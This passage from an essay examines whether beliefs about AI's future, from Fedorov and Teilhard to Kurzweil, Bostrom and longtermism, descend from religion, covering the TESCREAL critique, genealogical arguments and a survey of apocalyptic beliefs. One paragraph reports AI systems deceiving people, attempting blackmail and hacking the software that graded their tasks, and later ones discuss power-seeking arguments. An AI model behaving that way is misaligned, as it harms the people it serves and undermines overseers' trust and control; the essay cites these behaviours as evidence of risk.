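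|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Fedorov | People using science, with God working through them | Everyone who has ever lived | Conditional on human effort | No | No role | Documented acknowledgement |
| Teilhard | Christ, who draws evolution toward him | Everyone, or only those who accept Omega | Certain | No | No essential role | Documented acknowledgement |
| Kurzweil | Machines that people merge with | People alive at the time and their successors | Close to certain | 2045 | Ending death and waking up the universe | Resemblance, perhaps a shared intermediary |
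| Bostrom | People who reduce existential risk | Mostly people not yet born, some perhaps simulated | Conditional | No | Reaching a vast future, which it could also destroy | Shared intermediaries |
| Sutton | Nobody | The most intelligent agents, whether machines or augmented people | Certain | No | Carrying intelligence to its next stage | Reoccupation at most |
| Thiel and Leo XIV | Christ | In Christian teaching, God offers salvation to all | Christ's return is certain in Christian teaching, but AI's effects depend on people | No | For Leo, serving people; for Thiel, growth, though fear of AI could bring tyranny | Documented acknowledgement |

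The evidence of Christian influence is clearest for Fedorov and Teilhard, but AI has no real part in the futures they hoped for. AI is central for Kurzweil, Bostrom and Sutton, but the evidence that they got their ideas from religion is much weaker. Tipler is the main exception, since he drew on Christian theologians and also expected intelligent machines to raise the dead.

Belief in God doesn't predict confidence in success. Teilhard and Fedorov were both Christians, but only Teilhard thought success was assured. Sutton and Bostrom, who leave God out, differ on this too. The four also disagree about who benefits. Fedorov's main beneficiaries are the dead and Bostrom's are the unborn, while Sutton's future need not include human beings.

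In all these visions, the present is part of a story about the whole of history, and technology matters to how the story goes. Karl Marx's view of history would also fit that description. A tradition also requires people to learn from one another, and the best candidate is a much narrower group, the network that grew up around the Extropians and their mailing list from the late 1980s.

### The TESCREAL network

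The best-known argument for treating these visions as one tradition is about that network. While working with the computer scientist Timnit Gebru, Émile Torres, a philosopher who used to belong to the network, coined the acronym TESCREAL, which stands for transhumanism, Extropianism, singularitarianism, cosmism, Rationalism, effective altruism and longtermism. Rationalism here means the community around Yudkowsky's website LessWrong, whose members try to reason better. Effective altruists try to use evidence to do as much good as they can.

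In a 2024 paper, Gebru and Torres argue that these movements drive the race to build artificial general intelligence (AGI), meaning AI that can match people at most kinds of mental work. They hold that the movements share people and institutions, descend from eugenics and want the same utopia. Torres also calls the movements, taken together, a secular religion. Any of these claims could be true without the others.

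There is strong evidence that these visions share people and institutions. In *Skeptical of the TESCREAL acronym*, Torres points out that Yudkowsky hired Ben Goertzel, who wrote *A Cosmist Manifesto*, to work at his institute. Goertzel popularised the term "AGI", which he got from Shane Legg, a former employee who later co-founded DeepMind. DeepMind got early funding from Thiel with the help of the Singularity Summit, a conference Thiel had started with Yudkowsky and Kurzweil. According to Religion News Service's *Is a secular religion propelling the AI race*, Sam Altman has said that Yudkowsky was "critical in the decision" to start OpenAI. Many of Anthropic's founders and some of its early backers had ties to effective altruism.

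It is less clear how far the network extends. In Truthdig's *The Acronym Behind Our Wildest AI Dreams and Nightmares*, Torres counted anyone "linked to more than one" of the seven movements as a TESCREAList. A link can be as slight as praising a book. Torres has since written that nearly everyone in Silicon Valley is a transhumanist. One reader replied that the figure was probably below 20% even among employees of technology companies. Neither cited a survey. Ozy Brennan writes in *The “TESCREAL” Bungle* that many people who work on AI have never heard of any of these movements.

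The network also brought together people who had started separately. Oliver Krüger distinguishes transhumanists, who wanted to improve human beings, from four writers who expected machines to replace humans: Moravec, Tipler, Kurzweil and the AI pioneer Marvin Minsky. He says that none of the four referred to the transhumanist movement before the early 2000s. Some transhumanists were reading Tipler and Kurzweil by then, so at first the influence may have run mostly from these writers to the transhumanists.

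### Descent from eugenics

Eugenicists tried to improve the human population by controlling who had children. DAIR's *The TESCREAL Bundle*, a page from Gebru's research institute, traces much of the motivation for building AGI to twentieth-century British and American eugenics. According to Jaiswal (2025), whose *The TESCREAL Bundle* summarizes the 2024 paper, Gebru and Torres distinguish two waves of eugenics. The first began with Francis Galton in the nineteenth century and relied on breeding, which sometimes meant preventing people from having children. The second began in the 1990s, when genetic engineering raised the prospect of changing people within a single generation. Gebru and Torres treat the seven movements as examples of the second wave, connected to the first by transhumanism.

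Julian Huxley, who popularised the word "transhumanism", directly connects transhumanism to eugenics, since he was president of the British Eugenics Society from 1959 to 1962. But support for eugenics was so common among educated people of his time that it can't show that these thinkers belonged to one lineage. Teilhard wanted a form of eugenics too, although he was a Jesuit, and so did socialists and conservatives with no interest in transhumanism.

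Gebru and Torres also say that the old prejudices persist in the movement. Their evidence includes an email that Bostrom sent to the Extropians' list in the 1990s, in which he used a racial slur and wrote that Black people were less intelligent than white people. He apologised for the email and repudiated it in 2023, but Torres objects that he did not take back the claim about intelligence. Torres also quotes a passage in which Bostrom listed, among existential risks, the chance that less intelligent people would have more children until humanity became "less brainy but more fertile". Bostrom added in the same passage that IQ scores had been rising and that evolution was probably too slow for such a change to matter.

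A blogger replies in *Against TESCREALISM* that, by this reasoning, anyone whose great-great-grandfather was a eugenicist would be a eugenicist too. That is a fair answer to the claim about descent, but not to the claim about present attitudes. The evidence for those attitudes comes mostly from statements by prominent people, and it can't show how common the attitudes are among the many thousands of people in the seven movements.

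Forced sterilisation also differs in an important way from a person's decision to take a drug or have an embryo tested. Many transhumanists defend only voluntary choices like these. Critics can answer that if enough parents made the same choice, disabled people might become less welcome, even though nobody had been forced.

The weakest part is the step from eugenics to AGI. Someone building a machine that can prove theorems and write programs isn't selecting among people. An enthusiasm for measuring intelligence may connect the two projects, but a computer scientist could want such a machine without ranking anybody.

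### One utopia or several

Torres uses a story about a party in Silicon Valley to argue that these visions share one utopia. One guest wants machines to solve the world's problems and then settle the universe. Another wants everyone to become digital and join them. A third doesn't mind if the machines replace us, as long as they are conscious, and a fourth wouldn't object if the machines slaughtered every human. A fifth wants people who decline to be uploaded to be left in peace. Torres concludes that these are "relatively small variations" on one vision, in which conscious posthumans fill the universe and live in abundance.

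Brennan, a rationalist writer, accepts part of this. Yudkowsky wants to stop AI research and the venture capitalist Marc Andreessen thinks delay would cause deaths, but both believe that human minds aren't unique, that the future will soon become very strange, and that our descendants should spread to other stars. Brennan compares them to Republicans and Democrats, who seem to disagree about everything, though a medieval peasant would notice that both believe in elections and free speech. An outsider unfamiliar with transhumanism could easily miss what Yudkowsky and Andreessen both take for granted, and the TESCREAL label can help them see it.

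Brennan objects that Torres treats people who hold one of the beliefs as if they held them all. An effective altruist may worry about AI without wanting to become posthuman or settle space. Brennan later told Religion News Service that agreement can be shallow even on the shared beliefs. Andreessen expects AI to change the world about as much as the internet did. Many people who work on AI safety expect it either to kill everyone or to let us live as immortals in a Dyson sphere, a vast structure that captures the energy of a star.

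Torres replies that closely related groups can fight viciously, and that effective altruists and accelerationists disagree mostly about timing. Both want to build a civilization that spans many galaxies. Torres has also said that effective altruists who care only about global poverty or animal welfare are not TESCREALists.

That second reply is fair to those effective altruists, but it weakens the argument. If only people who share the vision count as TESCREALists, then TESCREALists share it by definition, and their membership of the seven movements is no longer evidence of anything. The first reply is more convincing to people who think about galaxies than to people who think about their own children. Someone thinking about their children may see more difference between the guest who would allow the slaughter and the guest who wouldn't than between either guest and a person who never thinks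 about space.

Politics also divides the movement. Torres describes its core as a libertarian version of transhumanism, but James Hughes, who helped Bostrom and others found the World Transhumanist Association in 1998, is on the left. Bungacast's *Are We Living in Fast Times* (2025) is an interview with him and Eli Sennesh, a postdoctoral researcher at Vanderbilt University, about an essay in which they liken the attack on TESCREAL to a conspiracy theory and call for a left-wing futurism. The comparison is unfair to Torres in one respect, because the movement's members worked together openly and wrote a great deal about it.

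### "Secular religion"

Torres argues that atheists in the twentieth century missed the meaning and hope that religion had given people, so they invented a new religion. It offers eternal life, a heaven we build ourselves, and superintelligent AI as its god. People who die too soon can hope for resurrection through cryonics. After leaving an evangelical upbringing, Torres too found that transhumanism filled "a religion-shaped hole".

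The description fits the Extropians fairly well, because Max More wanted his philosophy to do what religion had done for people. For most of the others, the evidence is only that they resemble religion. Brennan answers that atheists have looked for purpose in improving the world at least since the *Humanist Manifesto* of 1933, and that this is perfectly natural. Brennan is "all for religion" if the word covers a community that works for a better world.

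Brennan's answer leaves out what is unusual about these movements, since most humanists don't expect a machine to abolish death. But Torres's description is weaker evidence than it seems that these beliefs descend from religion. If atheists invented a substitute for religion because they felt its absence, the new beliefs fill the same need as the old ones but didn't necessarily come from them.

### Bostrom's secular family tree

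Some transhumanists have made the opposite mistake. Krüger argues that Bostrom and Hughes gave the movement an ancestry made up mostly of critics of religion, such as Condorcet, Haldane, Bernal and Huxley, and ignored Teilhard. He calls this a constructed tradition, and Hagemeister makes much the same complaint about Russian cosmism.

Bostrom's essay "A History of Transhumanist Thought" (2005) partly supports Krüger. Bostrom traces transhumanism to rational humanism, which relies on science and reason instead of revelation, and he leaves Teilhard out of this history. But the essay also includes myth and religion. It begins with Gilgamesh's search for immortality and quotes the Renaissance philosopher Pico della Mirandola, who imagined God telling Adam that he was free to shape himself.

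Bostrom's essay quotes Huxley's declaration that the human species can transcend itself if it wishes, and dates it to 1927. Huxley published those words in 1957, after a decade of friendship with Teilhard. The wrong date makes Huxley's transhumanism appear to have long preceded their meeting. The mistake was probably honest, and Huxley did hold similar views before they met, but the essay doesn't mention that the two men had discussed these questions.

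Krüger goes too far when he says there is no factual evidence that Haldane and Bernal were forerunners. Links through Dyson and Ćirković connect them to Bostrom's argument about the size of the future, though not to transhumanism as a whole. Ćirković, who collaborated with Bostrom, also counted Teilhard among the forerunners of his field, grouping the priest with the atheists. Hughes has written about religion at length since the book that Krüger criticises, and his 2012 history covers Christian and Buddhist millennialism.

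In *Superintelligence*, Bostrom avoided the word "singularity" partly because it had acquired an "almost millenarian" aura. Krüger notices that some theologians also want to separate transhumanism from religion, but for the opposite reason. Oliver Dürr, for example, traces transhumanism through Huxley and More, leaves out Tipler, and presents the movement as a false substitute for Christianity. Tipler, a physicist who believes in the resurrection, is inconvenient both for atheists who want transhumanism to be scientific and for Christians who want it to be godless.

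### Where the goal of general AI came from

Seth Lazar, a philosopher who studies AI at the Australian National University, told Religion News Service that the TESCREAL account is "highly polemical" and ignores strands in the history of AI that don't fit it. Torres replied that the term is fairly new and more people are using it, and that there is good reason to be upset about such a powerful and dangerous movement. This answers the complaint about tone but not the one about history. Torres had given a better answer in 2023, granting that Microsoft and Google want profit and that the movement's beliefs only partly explain the AI race. But in a later encyclopedia entry, Torres wrote that the race "emerged to fulfill the cosmic mission of realizing utopia".

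The goal is older than any of the seven movements. The proposal for the 1956 workshop at Dartmouth College, where the field got its name, included the conjecture, quoted in an IBM introduction to the subject, that every feature of intelligence can be described so precisely that a machine could simulate it. Huxley's essay "Transhumanism" appeared a year after the workshop. The conjecture contains no promise of immortality, and a scientist could want to test it out of curiosity about how thinking works.

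The early projects failed. According to Temple University's *Artificial General Intelligence*, most researchers moved to narrower problems in the 1970s and 1980s, partly because the original problem had proved so hard. By the late 1990s, some researchers were frustrated with programs that could do only one thing, such as play chess. In Scientific American's *In the Race to Artificial General Intelligence, Where’s the Finish Line*, the computer scientist Melanie Mitchell says people used the term "AGI" to try to get back to the field's original goal.

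Gebru and Torres's account is most useful here. Transhumanists didn't invent the goal of building AGI, but Goertzel and Legg were among those who revived it when most of the field had given it up. Fortune's *What is AGI* (2024) describes DeepMind, founded in 2010, as one of the first companies that explicitly set out to build AGI. OpenAI followed in 2015. Both had founders or early backers from the network, at a time when ordinary investors had much less reason to think the idea would be profitable.

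Commerce explains more of what came later. OpenAI's charter, as Hendrix (2025) notes in *Should AGI Really Be the Goal of Artificial Intelligence Research*, defines AGI as systems that "outperform humans at most economically valuable work". Investors can see that such systems would be worth a lot of money without holding any view about the destiny of the universe. Meta announced in January 2024 that it was pursuing general intelligence, less than three years after it had renamed itself to concentrate on virtual worlds. Because it changed direction so quickly, Meta was probably following the market.

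Governments have had their own reasons to pursue AI. In 1982 Japan began a ten-year project to build computers that could reason, and the United States answered the next year with a large military programme. In November 2024 a commission that advises Congress on China recommended an effort on the scale of the Manhattan Project to reach AGI first. But OpenAI had been founded to build AGI nearly nine years earlier, so rivalry between states explains the recent hurry better than the original choice of goal.

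Science fiction is harder to separate from the rest. Boucher and McAvan (2026), in *The Digital Tech Broligarchy’s Interest in Left-Wing Science Fiction*, collect evidence that people who run AI companies admire the Scottish novelist Iain M. Banks, a socialist who hated the super-rich. His Culture novels describe an abundant society run by superintelligent, mostly kind machines. Demis Hassabis of DeepMind has called the books formative and the best picture of life after AGI. Musk has described himself as a utopian anarchist of the kind Banks wrote about, and Amodei discusses one of the novels in *Machines of Loving Grace*.

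Boucher and McAvan think the novels give these people a ready-made story to justify what they are doing, but don't think the novels determined what they did. They accept the TESCREAL account and add the novels to it. Still, Hassabis could have taken his hopes for AI from Banks without reading a transhumanist.

Fiction can also spread religious ideas to people who don't read theology. Stories by Vinge, who knew the religious literature on the far future, introduced the young Yudkowsky to the Singularity. Banks's fiction is less likely to have spread such ideas, because most people in his Culture choose to die after three or four centuries even though they could live forever.

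## When the origin of a belief is a reason to doubt it

Critics who trace ideas about AI to religion usually want readers to trust those ideas less. They make a genealogical argument, which treats a belief's origin as a reason to doubt it. Applied to AI, this argument needs three premises.

1. People hold the belief because of a religious inheritance.
2. That inheritance doesn't track the truth on this matter, so it would have produced the same belief even if the belief were false.
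3. The belief doesn't have enough support from anywhere else.

If all three premises are true, people who hold the belief should become less confident of it. Critics tend to focus on the first premise, and some offer only a resemblance as evidence for it. An essay published by the Social Science Research Council lists stages that religious and secular prophecies share, including a tribulation, a climax in which humanity's survival is at stake, a rescue and a utopia. Its secular example of a rescue is scientists working out at the last second how to divert an asteroid. But any real danger that people narrowly avert will have much the same stages. Asteroids do hit planets, and in 2022 NASA changed the path of a small one by crashing a spacecraft into it.

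### The genetic fallacy

The Greek philosopher Xenophanes remarked about 2,500 years ago that if horses could paint, they would paint gods that looked like horses. Srinivasan (2019), in *Genealogy, Epistemology and Worldmaking*, uses the remark to show why genealogical arguments are appealing and what they fail to prove. Xenophanes explains why the Greeks believed in gods with human bodies, and most readers feel that the explanation counts against the belief, but such gods might still exist. Someone who concludes that a belief is false because of where it came from commits the genetic fallacy, a term that Morris Cohen and Ernest Nagel coined in 1934. A few years later, the philosopher Hans Reichenbach insisted that how people discover a theory is a separate question from what justifies it. The distinction mattered to him personally because the Nazis had condemned his work as Jewish in origin.

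A belief's origin can still be evidence. White (2010), in *You just believe that because*, considers his belief that a man called Tom has a baby boy. He believes it because he remembers that the baby's name is Owen, and this memory both explains and justifies the belief. If he then finds out that he only dreamed the name, he loses his reason to think the baby is a boy but gains no reason to think it is a girl, so he should go back to roughly even odds.

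Probability theory gives the same answer. Let *H* be a claim and *B* the fact that a tradition teaches it. Then

*P*(*H* | *B*) / *P*(not *H* | *B*) = [*P*(*H*) / *P*(not *H*)] × [*P*(*B* | *H*) / *P*(*B* | not *H*)].

If the tradition would have taught the claim whether or not it was true, the last fraction equals 1, and the teaching doesn't change the odds, which then depend only on the other evidence. They may be very low, as with a particular date for the Second Coming, or quite high. A successful genealogical argument therefore removes one reason for a belief without adding any evidence against it.

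Origins also affect how much weight agreement deserves. Suppose ten researchers reach the same conclusion independently, and each one's agreement doubles the odds that it is true. Together they multiply the odds by 1,024, but if nine of them had copied the tenth, the ten would only double the odds. Many people who worry about AI learned to do so from the same few writers, so their agreement is weaker evidence than it would be if they had reached their view independently. The same is true of people who learned from one another that the worry is silly. Secular groups such as mailing lists can spread a shared mistake just as well as churches can, so this problem is not specific to religion.

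Srinivasan doubts that genealogical arguments can show that people lack knowledge, and counts White among the philosophers who agree with her. In the most promising version, a belief is unsafe if a different upbringing would easily have led the same person to the opposite view. She tests this on her own feminism, with a critic who points out that she would think differently if she had been educated differently. She replies that she reflects on women's experiences, which is a different and better method than believing whatever her teachers said. The critic will answer that she can call her method better only by assuming that feminism is true, but the critic must also assume that feminism is false to call her method indoctrination.

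The argument also casts doubt on the critic's own standards of evidence, since those came from an upbringing too. Srinivasan observes that philosophers are much more likely to accept the rule about unsafe beliefs if they trained at Oxford in recent years.

An AI safety researcher can answer as Srinivasan does and say that the worry comes from experiments, not from the Book of Revelation. Whether this is a good answer depends on what the experiments show, and some beliefs about AI are much easier to test than others.

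### A claim about extinction and a claim about value

The genealogical argument against the claim that AI could cause human extinction fails at the third premise, because there is other evidence. It fails even if people first found the claim believable because Christianity had accustomed them to the idea of the end of the world, and even if Christian prophecy contains no information about computers.

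In *The Adolescence of Technology* (January 2026), Amodei gives some evidence that AI could be dangerous. AI systems have deceived people, attempted blackmail and cheated at tasks by hacking the software that set them. Amodei compares training these systems to growing something instead of building it, and developers can't reliably predict the result. He argues that a system would be dangerous if it combined great ability with persistent goals and poor human control, and that people can recognize this danger without knowing exactly how a disaster would happen. A reader from any religious background can check the tests and judge the reasoning.

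This evidence supports the word "could", but not the claim that AI will almost certainly kill everyone, which Amodei rejects. The usual case for that stronger claim starts from the fact that power is useful for nearly any goal. Its proponents argue that a system trained on many different tasks would learn this and eventually seek power over the whole world. Amodei thinks they mistake a "vague conceptual argument" for proof, and reports that real systems have a much messier mixture of motives. If he is right, people who are nearly certain of doom are more confident than the evidence allows, possibly because of a religious inheritance or because they find the conceptual argument stronger than he does.

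The Uehiro Oxford Institute's *Dreaming of the end of the world* (2024) distinguishes the public's fascination with catastrophe from experts' reasons for expecting one. People may enjoy films about climate breakdown because they like stories about the end, but climate scientists rely on measurements. The post applies this distinction to p(doom), slang for a person's estimate of the chance that AI will bring catastrophe, and says it is probably too soon to judge whether the experts who predict doom are responding to good evidence. Since 2024, researchers have collected many more examples of AI systems misbehaving, which strengthens the case that the danger is real but doesn't show how large it is.

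The claim that an extra happy person makes the world better, other things being equal, is harder to defend in this way. Bostrom's "Astronomical Waste" relies on something like it, and Moynihan thinks it echoes the old conviction that the best cosmos is the fullest one. Even if he is right about its source, no experiment could show whether the claim is true. Philosophers defend it with general principles and with judgments about imaginary populations, and a critic can say that the same conviction shaped those judgments too.

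Srinivasan explains the difference by comparing two kinds of disagreement. William Paley, who died before Darwin was born, believed that living things showed the work of a designer, but he would probably have changed his mind if he had seen Darwin's evidence. A Christian and a Hindu, by contrast, may know all the same facts and still disagree, and neither has a neutral reason to think that they were the lucky one who grew up with the truth. Disputes about AI's dangers are mostly like Paley's case, while disputes about the value of extra lives are more like the one between the Christian and the Hindu. Someone brought up to hope for release from the cycle of rebirth might look at Bostrom's empty galaxies and feel no loss, and learning more about the galaxies wouldn't change that.

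The genealogical argument also applies to the longtermist's opponents, because their values have origins too. Many of them think it wrong to neglect the poor in distant countries, since every living person matters equally. That belief owes at least as much to Christianity as the preference for a full universe does. A critic who rejects one value because of its religious ancestry would have to reject the other, or explain why only one of them needs independent support. Test results can therefore support the claim about extinction despite its origin, whereas the argument leaves the claim about value in roughly the same position as competing values.

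Even a large loss of confidence in the value claim would leave Bostrom's total enormous, if people treat doubts about values like doubts about facts. Suppose a longtermist comes to think there is only a one-in-a-thousand chance that extra happy lives are good in themselves. Multiplying that chance by 10<sup>38</sup> lives still gives 10<sup>35</sup>. The critic needs a separate argument, unrelated to religion, that moral doubts shouldn't be treated this way.

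### Confidence that humanity will endure

People who dismiss the risk of extinction may also have inherited their view from religion. In Genesis, God promises after the Flood never again to destroy every living thing. Richard Price trusted providence to steer humanity toward the millennium, and Teilhard thought the universe would be absurd if humanity failed. An unbeliever who feels sure that humanity will survive may have kept this confidence after giving up the belief in God that justified it.

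The three premises apply here in the same way, and again the third is decisive. The best independent support for this confidence is that our species has survived for about 300,000 years. If natural dangers had carried a one in 10,000 risk of extinction each year, the chance of surviving that long would have been about e<sup>−30</sup>, or one in ten trillion. Our survival is some evidence that the natural risk is much lower, although nobody would be alive to observe a different outcome. It is almost no evidence about machines that did not exist until recently. The genealogical argument therefore applies as much to someone who uses the long record to dismiss AI risk as to someone who is certain of doom.

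People may also have a motive for this confidence. *Belief in the immortal soul makes believers more accepting* (Levesque, 2016) describes five studies that compared belief in literal immortality with the hope of living on symbolically, such as through one's children or work. Believers in a literal afterlife were more willing to accept that the world might end. This makes sense, because a reputation, unlike an immortal soul, can't survive the end of the world. If the finding holds more widely, losing a religion could make someone more reluctant to believe in extinction, which is the opposite of what critics of AI safety usually suggest.

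### Hughes's typology of millennial errors

A bias is a tendency to err in a particular direction, so a critic who alleges one should say what the error is, who makes it more often and compared with whom, and how an observer could recognise the correct answer. Disliking where a belief came from is not enough. The two usual charges, neglecting people alive today and being overconfident about the future, can both meet this standard.

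James Hughes made an early attempt to list the errors in *Millennial tendencies in responses to apocalyptic threats*, an essay in *Global Catastrophic Risks* (2008), edited by Bostrom and Ćirković. He was then a director of the World Transhumanist Association (Cannon 2008, *James Hughes on Apocalypticism and Millennialism*). Earlier researchers had shown that personality and culture affect how people see the risks of handguns, nuclear power and genetically modified food. Hughes argued that a deeper set of biases affects how people think about threats to the whole species. He found these biases in China and India as well as in Europe, and in secular movements such as revolutionary socialism and fascism.

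Hughes begins with the divisions among Christians. Premillennialists, who expect Christ to bring about the millennium, can easily become fatalistic about improving the world beforehand. Postmillennialists have more reason to act, and amillennialists expect no literal thousand-year kingdom on Earth. He then considers outlooks that often accompany millennialism and can combine. Utopians are so sure of a good ending that they underestimate the dangers on the way. Apocalyptic thinkers overestimate the dangers, or regard disaster as inevitable and stop trying to prevent it. Messianic thinkers wait for a saviour and may neglect work that ordinary people could do.

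Some of these errors have counterparts in the history of AI. Tipler was utopian in this sense when he didn't worry about extermination by machines, and the young Yudkowsky planned for a superintelligence to be the saviour.

The typology is useful as a checklist, but as a theory it can explain too much, because a critic can call an estimate of AI risk apocalyptic if it looks high and utopian if it looks low. To test the theory, a researcher would first have to classify people's outlooks without relying on their risk estimates, and then check whether those estimates were wrong in the predicted direction.

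Millennial belief doesn't always do harm. The National Humanities Center credits postmillennial optimism in nineteenth-century America with encouraging campaigns against slavery and for better prisons and schools. Hughes hoped people could use the energy of millennialism without its distortions.

Some historical evidence supports the second premise of the genealogical argument, that eschatology doesn't track the truth. Christianity Today's *History of Second Coming* (1999), an interview, describes how Christian expectations changed with circumstances. After the Roman Empire legalised Christianity in the fourth century, Augustine helped to make amillennialism the dominant view. During the hopeful revivals of the early nineteenth century, evangelists thought the millennium was beginning, and two world wars later helped premillennialism to thrive. The scriptures were the same throughout, so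 these changes seem to have followed the mood of the times. Researchers could do a similar check for AI by seeing whether people's fears rise and fall with new evidence about the machines or with the general mood.

### A survey of beliefs about the end of the world

Hughes did not measure the biases he described. Psychologists have since measured some closely related beliefs in the general public. In *End of world beliefs are common, diverse*, Billet and colleagues (2026) developed a questionnaire in six pilot studies with 2,079 people, then surveyed 1,409 adults in the United States, including Catholics, mainline and evangelical Protestants, Jews, Muslims and people with no religion.

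The questionnaire measures five dimensions of belief about the end of the world: how soon it will come, whether humans will cause it, whether a divine or supernatural force will cause it, how much influence the respondent has over it, and whether it will ultimately be good or bad. Nearly a third of respondents believed the world would end in their lifetime, according to *Apocalyptic beliefs are no longer fringe*, UBC Psychology's account of the research.

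Petrova (2026), in *Apocalyptic views are surprisingly common among Americans*, reports that the researchers randomly assigned each person to read about one of five kinds of risk: economic, environmental, geopolitical, societal or technological. Unregulated AI was one of the technological risks. Respondents then rated how severe the risk was and how much of it they could tolerate. They also said whether they would support extreme action against it, such as martial law or spending a huge part of the national budget.

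People who thought the end of the world was near, and that humans were causing it, saw the risks as more severe and were more willing to support extreme action. People who thought a divine force would cause the end were less willing to support such action. These links remained after the researchers allowed for political conservatism, neuroticism, religious fundamentalism and a general tendency to believe in conspiracies.

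The result for divine causes fits Hughes's worry about fatalism and waiting for a saviour. But the two beliefs about causes are separate dimensions, so one person can hold both, as Fedorov did when he wrote that God restores the world through us. Most respondents of every religious background thought humans had some part in the fate of the species.

People who thought the end would be good tolerated more risk, as one might expect, but they also gave more support to extreme action against the risks, which puzzled the researchers. Matthew Billet, who led the study, told DW that part of the explanation may be that people who believe their actions matter and that a utopia will follow can put up with threats that distress others. That would explain the tolerance better than the support for martial law.

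The survey offers limited support to critics of AI strategists, partly because it didn't test whether anyone's estimate of a risk was correct. If a danger is grave, people who see it as grave and want drastic action are right, and the less worried respondents are mistaken. Billet and his colleagues say only that these beliefs affect how populations respond to risks, whether or not the beliefs are accurate.

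The survey also can't show what caused what. An engineer who discovered that an AI system could help terrorists make a virus might then start to believe that the end was near and that humans would cause it. This engineer would give the same answers as someone who had absorbed those beliefs from sermons and disaster films. And if respondents were divided evenly among the five kinds of risk, only about 280 of them read about technology. Few if any would have planned AI policy for a living, and the public's survey answers about martial law may not predict how specialists spend a budget.

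The study also doesn't show that secular people inherit religious expectations. Respondents with no religion thought the end was less imminent than religious respondents did. A fairer test would compare AI researchers with similar technical training, some brought up in churches that preached about the end times and some brought up without religion. If the first group gave higher estimates of the chance of doom, and those estimates moved less when the evidence changed, the charge of bias would have real support.

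### Amodei's warnings

Some people building AI also worry that religious habits of thought distort discussion of it. In the 2024 essay *Machines of Loving Grace*, Amodei complained that leaders of AI companies and people who warn about AI risk often talk as though they personally had to bring about the world after AGI, "like a prophet leading their people to salvation". He called it dangerous to see practical technological goals in essentially religious terms.

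In his 2026 essay, he applied the warning to fears about AI. He wrote that when worry about AI peaked in 2023 and 2024, some of the least sensible people became the most prominent, using language reminiscent of religion or science fiction and demanding extreme measures without evidence to justify them. In a footnote, he added that prophecies of doom and salvation are unhelpful for basically the same reasons.

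Amodei complains that quasi-religious thinking makes people too sure of the outcome, and that it sounds strange and provokes a political backlash. The second complaint could be true even if the people who sound strange are right. The blogger Zvi, in *On The Adolescence of Technology*, objected that Amodei was striking down anyone who speaks too plainly, and was treating the two sides as equally at fault when they clearly were not. That is a reasonable answer to the second complaint, since a warning about a real catastrophe may have to sound alarming. It doesn't answer the first, because a person can speak plainly and still claim more certainty than the evidence supports.

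Amodei sometimes fell into the habit himself. He described the arrival of powerful AI as an inevitable "rite of passage" that will test who we are as a species, and wrote that the outcome will depend on our spirit and our soul. He also runs a company that earns money from AI, which critics can point to as a second possible origin of his belief that the technology can't be stopped. Neither fact refutes the belief, which he supported by arguing that if democratic countries held back, authoritarian ones would carry on. But the conclusion may have been less certain than it sounded. In January he called even a substantial slowdown "fundamentally untenable", though he allowed for a slight one, and by September he was asking the whole industry to slow down.

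## Do these visions lead to neglect of people alive now?

Critics who accuse longtermists of neglecting living people may mean that longtermism gives them too little weight, that its supporters spend too little on them, or that publicity about extinction draws attention away from harms AI already causes. These charges need separate evidence, because a philosopher can put the far future first in theory and still give a tenth of their salary to malaria charities.

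### How the theory ranks living people

Critics often quote a passage about the ripple effects of saving a life from Nick Beckstead's 2013 doctoral thesis, *On the Overwhelming Importance of Shaping the Far Future*. Beckstead thought that saving a life in a rich country would probably do more for the long run, because rich countries innovate more and their workers produce more. It therefore seemed to him "substantially more important" than saving a life in a poor country, other things being equal.

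Beckstead was adding up the consequences of saving a life for everyone else, most of whom haven't been born. He didn't mean that a Malawian's life is worth less to the person living it. But his reasoning makes a sick child's claim to help depend on the economy around the child, which critics find repellent. The cost of saving a life also differs greatly between countries. Malaria nets save a life for a few thousand dollars, while American regulators approve safety rules that cost millions of dollars for each death they prevent. The wider benefits of saving a life would have to be roughly a thousand times larger in the rich country before a donor had reason to switch to saving lives there.

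Greaves and MacAskill were even blunter in the 2019 draft of *The Case for Strong Longtermism*, where they wrote that people evaluating actions can often "simply ignore" the effects of the first hundred or even thousand years, at least to begin with. They called short-run effects little more than tie-breakers. They dropped the passage from the 2021 version, but the argument still supports it. The argument gives everyone equal weight, and the eight billion people alive now make up less than one part in a hundred trillion of the 10<sup>24</sup> people in the paper's main estimate. If an action does affect the far future, the interests of people alive now will hardly ever change how it is judged.

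The charge of neglect is mostly right as a description of strong longtermism. One reply is that morality also includes constraints, such as people's rights, which Greaves and MacAskill allow for. These constraints forbid killing or robbing living people for the sake of the future, but not leaving them to die of malaria, because on most views a donor who funds something else doesn't violate anyone's rights.

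In *Focus Attention on Accountability for AI*, a position paper for the campaign group AlgorithmWatch, Loi, Müller and Spielkamp (2025) object to longtermists' method. They argue that expected-value calculations have no place for dignity or autonomy, so whenever longtermist concerns compete with present harms, "one framework is designed to override the other". They also argue that longtermists have a reason to care about present harms, because human rights violations can erode democracy, and countries with failing democracies may be unable to cooperate against a threat to everyone. A longtermist could accept this and defend living people's rights as a means to a good future, though AlgorithmWatch would presumably find that reason inadequate.

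Another reply, based on moral uncertainty, is that a person who isn't sure strong longtermism is true shouldn't act as if it were certain. Multiplying each theory's probability by its stakes wouldn't help people alive now, because the far future's much larger stakes would still outweigh theirs. Some philosophers instead propose a "moral parliament", in which each theory gets delegates in proportion to how likely it seems, and the delegates bargain. Someone who thought strong longtermism 60% likely might end up devoting about 60% of their giving to the far future. Nobody has settled how the delegates should bargain, but most people who divide their donations between causes already do something similar.

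### What a small reduction in risk is worth to the living

Defenders can also accept the critics' starting point and count only people alive now. Gregory Lewis did this in a 2018 essay, "The Person-Affecting Value of Existential Risk Reduction". Using a rough model, he estimated that reducing existential risk would cost thousands of dollars for each year of life saved. A health service in a rich country would consider that good value, although the best charities working in poor countries save a year of life for less money.

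Carl Shulman and Elliott Thornley applied ordinary government cost-benefit analysis in "How Much Should Governments Pay to Prevent Catastrophes?" (2023). They supposed that the United States could lower the risk of a global catastrophe by 0.1 percentage points over a decade for $400 billion. That would save about 330,000 American lives on average, at $1.2 million each, well within what the government already pays to prevent deaths. They also argued that democratic governments can't base policy on strong longtermism, because it would justify extreme sacrifices by the people who elect them.

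The same reduction looks larger when the whole world counts. Suppose that eight billion people are alive, that the catastrophe would kill all of them, and that a programme lowers its probability by 0.1 percentage points. The expected number of lives saved is

8,000,000,000 × 0.001 = 8,000,000.

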